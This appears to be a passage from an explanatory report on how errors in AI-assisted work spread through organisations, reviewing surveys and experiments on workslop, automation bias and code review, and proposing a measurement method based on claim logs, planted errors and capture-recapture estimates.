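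Recipients would have spent most of that time even if the sender had not used AI. The extra time was only about 20 minutes, according to AB magazine, an accountancy publication. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the annual cost to about $1.6 million. The calculation also leaves out any time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender an hour and took an extra 20 minutes of the recipient's time, the company would save 40 minutes overall, but the recipient might still resent it. In the survey, 42% of recipients said they now found the sender less trustworthy.

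People may also disagree about what counts as workslop. UNLEASH (2025), a news site about human resources, reports that 53% of workers admitted some of the work they send might be workslop.

A bigger limitation is that recipients can report only the poor work they recognised. The refrigerator memo would not have counted, because the analyst's colleague and manager both found it useful. A high rate of reported workslop might mean that people are stopping bad work before it spreads. The sponsor, BetterUp, also has a commercial interest, since it advertises its employee-development platform alongside the results.

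### Managers' reports of AI mistakes

Resume.org, a website for job seekers, polled 1,146 American managers in January 2026. HCAMag's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* reports that 70% had seen at least one AI-related mistake by someone who reported to them in the past year. 59% had spent extra time correcting or redoing work, 45% said other co-workers had to help fix the mistakes, and nearly 40% said mistakes had harmed clients.

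It is unclear whether the 59% refers to all managers or only to those who had seen a mistake. If it refers only to those who had seen one, the share of all managers would be about 41% (0.70 × 0.59). The published results also don't include a comparison with mistakes that employees made without AI, which managers have to correct too.

HCAMag cites an earlier report that people lost nearly four hours to fixing mistakes and filling gaps for every ten hours AI seemed to save. That would still leave a net saving of about six hours, but the people who do this extra work may not be the ones who save time.

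Two other 2025 surveys also relied on self-reports. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG asked employees about unchecked AI use and mistakes at work. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, asked knowledge workers about their critical thinking when they use AI. People can report that they skipped a check, but not a mistake they never noticed. Someone who says they think less hard with AI may be delegating sensibly or missing errors, and researchers would have to examine the work to find out which.

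### When correcting an error takes effort

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know where the errors are. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the 2,784-person annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

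People who had to type a correction changed fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. But they rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). Once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent, accuracy no longer differed. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any figure.

The group with the higher accuracy may still have done the worse job, because rejecting a correct figure may take the reviewer a minute of typing, while accepting a wrong one can affect everyone who later uses the data.

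Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. Someone reviewing the refrigerator memo would have had even less help, because they had no table to compare it with.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong did not matter either, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people without feedback do not become more wary of a bad chatbot. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, but fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes.

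Crowdworkers may also take less care than people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. The trials with physicians suggest that expertise reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### Errors credited to an AI "employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names and put them on organisation charts. Researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and analysed experimental results from 813 of them. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool,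 others that they came from a human employee called Alex, and the rest that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3.

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports no statistically significant differences overall. An effect appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their org charts. In that group, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents scored 16% lower on finding errors than those who thought an AI tool had. They also asked more often for someone else to review the work.

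Some accounts of the experiment don't mention that its overall result was null. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee, but leaves out the null result, as does the Fortune article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026).

The affected group was small. About 23% of the 813 surveyed managers worked at companies that listed AI agents, which would be roughly 190 people, or just over 60 for each supposed author. This split does not appear in the public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), and the full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers planned the comparison or found it afterwards.

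In an early draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the 16% is a fall from 0.44 to about 0.37 in a score that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. Requests for another review rose from 50% to about 72%. But the descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Finance managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while those in the other group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. The second group may have checked ALEX-3 less because it seemed more established.

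In the comparison group, 98% requested a further review by another reviewer when it was free, but only 45% did when it could cost them money. Matthew Kropp of BCG described the extra requests about ALEX-3 to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". A second review can catch what the first one missed, but it takes a colleague's time, and the first reviewer may look less closely if they expect a second review.

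### The "knowledge decay" argument

In a June 2026 Harvard Business Review article, professors Matthias Holweg (Oxford) and Thomas Davenport (Babson College) argue that these costs build up over time, a process they call "knowledge decay". The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) summarises their argument. Employees produce AI-assisted work that looks polished but contains mistakes, and colleagues lose time checking or redoing it. The errors compound as work passes between departments, until the company makes decisions on bad information and its staff no longer trust internal documents.

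Holweg and Davenport mainly criticise companies that push AI into every task, but they think models trained on a company's own data can add value.

There is evidence for parts of this process. The workslop survey suggests that employees receive poor AI-assisted work and lose time on it. Singh and Pawar's chain of models turned false figures into false calculations and explanations, and the Georgia cases show that a judge can sign an order containing invented citations. But nobody seems to have measured whether a company's documents contain more errors after it adopts AI. The Next Web notes that the article only synthesises existing evidence, and that no controlled study has tested the idea.

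The same news report cites research in which most organisations saw no measurable return on their AI spending. This is weak evidence of knowledge decay, because a company can waste money on AI without accumulating false claims in its files.

The two effects in this argument, lost trust and the spread of errors, could also work against each other. If staff stop trusting internal documents, they will probably check them more often, which takes time but should stop some errors from spreading. False claims could therefore spread furthest in companies where people still trust what they read. Company files also contained mistakes before AI, and a model that compares a slide with its source memo might correct some of them. A test of the argument would have to compare the accuracy of documents from before and after the company adopted AI.

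### Twice as much code at one company

The closest thing to such a test comes from software development, and its results are more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that gave them unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other people can review before it becomes part of the code.

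Active developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI increased the number by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. The estimate is a range because some of the growth reached all developers at once and may have had other causes. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

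The researchers checked for a fall in quality by counting reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and individual developers' share of reverts did not rise when they started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These results are evidence against a rapid decline in quality, at least at a company that was unusually well prepared for AI. They may not apply to business documents, because a serious fault may stop a program from working, but a memo with a wrong figure looks the same as one with the right figure.

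#### More work for reviewers

The faster writing created work for the people who checked the code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
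| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total also grew so much. In the earlier period, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the total rose to 310 and 32% had none, about 99 went without human review, nine times as many. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author.

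Light review also occurs in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI in these projects were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### How well reverts measure quality

Someone reverts a change only after noticing a fault and deciding to undo the change rather than repair it. He et al. estimate that the number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

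The number of reverts can also rise while their share of pull requests stays the same or falls. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests rose faster. Developers were therefore undoing more changes each month, even though reverts made up a smaller share of the total. For a customer whose software breaks more often, it is little help that the company also made more changes that worked.

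Some damage may take longer to appear, since code can work today and still be hard for the next developer to understand or change. He et al. acknowledge that measuring reverts and quick fixes misses such problems, as well as many defects and service failures. At the refrigerator company, the nearest equivalent of a revert was the analyst's correction to the memo. A count of corrected memos would have included that one but missed the slide and the second estimate.

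#### From code to finished software

Reverts also can't show whether the additional code was useful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They combined its public records with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI tools in the study. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three types of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

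| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Reviewers may be stopping errors by rejecting bad code, or good code may be waiting for review. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

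The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users, either because the apps were poor or because people had not discovered them. The study measured quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it provides little evidence about how many faults the apps had.

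It suggests that doubling pull requests does not necessarily double what customers receive. It is also another reason for caution about reverts, because a faulty feature that nobody uses may never be reported or reverted.

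## Measuring error spread in a working organisation

An organisation can find out how far errors spread in its own work by following individual claims from one document to the next. A team of analysts who write memos for managers could do this in six steps:

1. Map the handoffs between people and models.
2. Log the important claims and note which ones came from a model.
3. Decide at random which assignments people do with AI and which without.
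4. Plant known errors in both kinds of assignment.
5. Record who catches each error and when.
6. Test people's beliefs again some weeks later.

### Handoffs and the claim log

The map should list what each person receives and what they can check it against. At the refrigerator company, the analyst received an answer with a reason, the colleague received a memo with a footnote, and the manager received a slide with no reason or footnote. Emails and file histories from recent projects are a better basis for the map than the official procedure, which may include reviews that people skip when busy.

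Each row of the log holds one claim, its date, the person who entered it, whether it came from a model, any source that person checked and the earlier claims it relies on. Logging every claim would take too long. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited 20 runs by deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write reports, and had about 8,800 items to check, an average of 440 per run. A team could instead log only figures and claims that a decision depends on, perhaps 40 per memo.

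People should also log the model answers they reject, or the record will contain only the ones they accepted. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly recommends logging when a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why.

### Claims as a directed graph

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here each point is a claim, and an arrow runs from it to every claim that someone derived from it. The main chain in the refrigerator case is:

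six-year lifetime → 17% replaced a year → 8,000 units in the memo → 8,000 units on the slide → the warehouse will pay for itself

Another arrow runs from the lifetime to the estimate for the second region. Some claims have more than one arrow coming in, such as the 8,000 in the memo, which also depends on the region's 48,000 refrigerators. When the supplier gives the correct lifetime, the team can follow the arrows forward and find five claims to recheck, including the slide that nobody corrected. The team can also follow the arrows backwards from a bad decision to the original mistake.

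The arrows must not form a loop. If a figure in a memo comes from a slide, and the slide's figure came from an earlier draft of the same memo, the figure may seem to have two sources. Logging each version of a document separately, with its date, shows that the slide's figure came from the memo.

Zhan and colleagues drew graphs like this of the errors made by three agents, from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce. They split each agent's research record into single claims and planned steps, and checked the claims against the documents the agent had retrieved. They drew an arrow between two errors if the later one followed logically from the earlier one, or if a planned step assumed that a false claim was true. They traced each chain back to its source error. In the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of source errors occurred in the first third of the run.

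That seems to favour early checks, but some of this pattern would appear even if the agents made mistakes at a constant rate, because an early error has more later steps to affect. The arrows also show only that one error could have led to another, since two false claims may both come from the same web page. Among the five agents whose plans the researchers could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier false claim, even though the researchers had chosen questions that tend to provoke hallucinations.

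Researchers used claim graphs on human writing long before chatbots. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) traced one belief about a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the claims that irrigation accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals and 40% of crop production across 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended at a document that had no supporting data and often did not even contain the figure. In about 9% of paths, a hedged claim, such as "approximately 70%", became a firm one.

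Those figures may still be roughly right, since Puy and colleagues estimate that irrigation could account for 45% to 90% of water withdrawals. But people also spread unsupported claims without AI, so a study needs a comparison group that works without it.

### Planting errors safely

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has planted test cases in its ordinary work since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team prepares evidence with a known answer and submits it as if it came from the police. By 2018, the target for test cases was 5% of each section's monthly casework. The laboratory keeps test fingerprints out of state and federal databases, and it tells police officers when it has used their names.

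An analytic team could give the same job to a coordinator who does not manage any of the analysts. The coordinator keeps a private list of the planted errors, with the correct version, location and removal date for each. No one may act on a memo or send it outside the team until the coordinator has cleared it. Planted errors also have to stay out of any folder that the company's chatbot searches, or the chatbot may repeat them to someone else. The team should not plant errors in live work that affects safety, pay or legal duties. It can use a copy of a finished project instead, though people may recognise it.

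Planting errors involves deception, so staff should agree to the tests in advance, without being told when they will happen. The coordinator should report results for each handoff and never use them to rate individuals. Afterwards, everyone who saw a planted error needs the correct figure and an explanation, because a bare retraction may leave the false claim in use. The ICO's guidance lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to test whether human review is meaningful.

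In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) describe a practical way to write realistic errors. They took sentences from AI research reports and altered them to imitate mistakes that models had made, such as citing the wrong source or reversing cause and effect. They then only had to confirm that the change made the sentence false, which is much quicker than checking an unfamiliar claim. They also included claims known to be true, which in a team's audit would show how often reviewers wrongly flag true claims.

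Someone also has to decide whether a vague comment such as "check the demand figures" counts as catching the wrong lifetime. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested the judges who made such decisions. The judges matched reviewers' comments on 47 documents against descriptions of the planted defects and of six sham defects per document. A judge who credits a reviewer with finding a sham defect is scoring too generously.

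### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by stage | Errors caught at a handoff ÷ errors that reached it | Planting errors and scoring each review |
| Survival rate | Errors still in the final version ÷ errors at the start | Planting errors and checking the final version |
| Time to detection | Time from an error's entry to the first person who flags it | Little, once the log has dates |
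| Dependent claims | Number of claims reached by following the arrows from an error | Everyone's time to keep the claim log |
| Rework hours | Time people spend correcting an error and the claims based on it | A short time diary |
| Changed decisions | Decisions that come out differently with the correct claim ÷ decisions that relied on the error | Managers' time to reconsider each decision |

An error should count as surviving if any false claim derived from it remains, even if the original has gone.

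Time to detection is misleading if it leaves out errors that nobody found. Suppose a team catches four of ten planted errors within two days and never finds the other six. The average for the four makes the team look quick. The share of errors caught within a fixed period, such as a week, is a better measure.

To test whether an error changed a decision, an organisation could ask a second manager to decide from a corrected memo without seeing the original. The correct figure of 3,000 units is below the warehouse's break-even point of 5,000, so the decision should change. If the correct figure had been 6,000, the chatbot's error would have made no difference to the lease.

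### The delayed test and the comparison without AI

About four weeks after the coordinator reveals the errors, people answer a short questionnaire. It includes a direct question about the fact and another that requires a new estimate that depends on it, because someone may remember a correction and still reason from the old claim. People should also say whether they believed the correction.

Each planted error should go to only part of the team, so that the others are a control group. If 30% of the people who saw an error give the false answer, compared with 12% of those who did not, the lasting effect is 18 percentage points. The coordinator can test a random half of the team straight after the correction and the other half four weeks later, since an early test may refresh people's memories. A small team will need to pool results from many errors.

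To compare work with and without AI, the coordinator plants the same errors in both kinds of assignment. One analyst might read the six-year lifetime in a saved chatbot answer, and another in a colleague's note. The team should also check a sample of finished memos for errors that nobody planted, because AI may change how many errors the work starts with. Suppose work with AI starts with 50 errors per 1,000 claims, of which 32% survive, and work without AI starts with 80, of which 25% survive. The AI-assisted work then ends up with fewer errors (16 compared with 20), despite its higher survival rate. The team should also compare the hours people spent on each kind of assignment.

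### Example: 1,000 claims and three handoffs

Suppose a set of memos contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. They pass through three handoffs, which miss 50%, 70% and 90% of the errors that reach them. The table shows how many errors remain, and what would happen if the first handoff missed only 25%:

| After | Errors left | Errors left with a better first check |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
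| First handoff | 25 | 12.5 |
| Second handoff | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Third handoff | 15.8 | 7.9 |

About 16 errors survive with the original checks and about 8 with the better first check. Because the rates multiply, halving the miss rate at any other handoff would also halve the final number. But at the third handoff, reviewers would have to catch 55% of the errors instead of 10%, which is probably much harder than going from 50% to 75% at the first. Catching an error early also keeps people from basing other claims on it.

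The prediction that 8 errors will survive assumes that the later reviewers still miss 70% and 90% of the errors that reach them. If the better first check mainly catches easy errors that the later reviewers would have caught anyway, as many as 12 or 13 could survive. The team should therefore measure all three handoffs again after improving the first.

False alarms also take time. If the first reviewer wrongly challenges 2% of the 950 correct claims, that makes 19 false alarms, compared with 25 real errors caught.

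### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors show how well reviewers perform but not how many natural errors a memo contains. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate that number. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many of the next catch have marks. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) explains how software engineers apply the same idea to reviewers and errors.

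Suppose two people review the same memo separately. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the first reviewer's errors (18 ÷ 30). If that reviewer finds 60% of all errors, the 24 are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the reviewers have found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves about 4 still to find. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* used a slightly adjusted formula to estimate the number of infections from two databases. That formula gives almost the same total here, with a 95% interval from about 34 to 45. Since the reviewers have already found 36 errors, up to about 9 may remain.

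That interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in matching the two lists. If the reviewers described three of the 18 shared errors so differently that the coordinator counted them as separate errors, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate would be 48.

#### Why reviewers who use the same model miss the same errors

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' chances of finding an error are unrelated. Suppose both check the memo with the same chatbot, and it contains another 20 errors that this chatbot can't recognise, such as a false refrigerator lifetime. One reviewer still finds 30 errors and the other 24, with 18 in common, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60. They would expect 4 errors to remain when there are 24.

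Two experiments with planted errors show how large this problem can be. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The other experiment is Singh and Pawar's test with 346 false financial figures. The estimates below apply the simple formula to their published counts:

| Reviewers | Errors found by either | Estimated total | True total | Estimated number missed | True number missed |
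|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, twice (Song) | 64 | 71–77 | 150 | 7–13 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (Song) | 85 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 (Singh and Pawar) | 301 | 310 | 346 | 9 | 45 |

Using two different models brought the estimate closer to the truth, but it was still much too low. Song could not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one, and matched findings to errors with a program that nobody had checked by hand. But Singh and Pawar found the same problem in all six pairings of their four models, where the true number of missed errors was five to ten times the estimate.

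Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were unrelated, the expected number would be less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

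People share blind spots too. Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on reviews by software professionals at NASA and found that it could seriously underestimate the number of errors with fewer than four reviewers. They recommend using at least four reviewers and a formula that allows for some errors being harder to find than others. A team that can't spare four people could have one reviewer check the sources and another use a model. Both have to cover the whole memo, because if they divide it, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

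### What could distort the results

#### Planted errors may be easier to find

Briand and colleagues describe an early method, proposed by Mills, that uses planted errors to estimate the number of natural ones. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural ones, the method assumes they found 75% of both kinds, which gives 40 natural errors in total. Critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find. If the reviewers had found only half of the natural errors, the total would be 60.

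The same problem makes survival rates from planted errors too low. The best source of errors to plant is probably the team's own past mistakes. The coordinator could collect errors that people found late and plant similar ones in new memos. Even these would leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

#### People and models may check more carefully during a test

*Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that forensic analysts behave differently in announced tests than in routine work. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on samples disguised as routine cases than on announced tests.

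Disguising a test takes care. Houston's staff recognised 51 (6%) of 861 completed test cases, a total that leaves out 40 checks analysts knew about. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and can explain how. The explanations help the laboratory improve the disguise, but the reward also made analysts unusually alert to tests.

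How well a model reviews work also depends on the prompt. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models caught only a small share of 145 errors planted in papers, but about twice as many when the prompt included one sentence telling them to verify the content. A team should therefore test models with the prompts its staff normally use.

#### Some claims have no agreed answer

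Even factual claims can be hard to settle. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds in which they weighed evidence from AI checkers that had disagreed with them. A team that counts natural errors should therefore keep the evidence for each verdict and let people challenge that verdict.

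A forecast can turn out wrong without anyone having made a mistake. If an analyst gives a new product an 80% chance of success and it fails, that one failure is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. The team can plant errors in the facts and arithmetic behind a forecast, and use the Brier score to assess the probabilities once the outcomes are known. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for the outcome, because models can share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

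### Costs, and which measure to choose

Planting three errors in each of 30 memos and tracking them would take about 50 hours if each error takes 20 minutes to prepare, each memo's three handoffs take 10 minutes each to score, and removing and explaining the errors takes 15 minutes per memo. Logging 40 claims per memo would add 20 hours at one minute per claim, shared among everyone who writes or edits the memos. Capture-recapture needs no planted errors, but someone has to review each memo a second time.

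Checking natural errors can take far longer. Huang and colleagues warn that a single difficult claim may take hours to verify. A permanent programme is also a larger commitment than one audit. Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff for a programme like Houston's, where spending on supplies in 2018 ranged from nothing for firearms to about $29,000 for toxicology.

If 30 of the 90 planted errors survive, the survival rate is 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this interval suggests because errors in the same memo have the same reviewers. A comparison of work with and without AI needs about 90 planted errors in each group to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 50% in survival rates.

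A team that can use only one measure should choose the survival rate of planted errors, and note where the caught ones were found. This rate counts errors that everyone missed, which rework hours leave out. Changed decisions matter more to the organisation, but most errors will not reverse a decision, so a small audit would include too few changed decisions to learn much from. If planting errors is unacceptable, the team can have two people check finished memos against the original sources without using the same model, and treat the capture-recapture estimate of total errors as a likely minimum.
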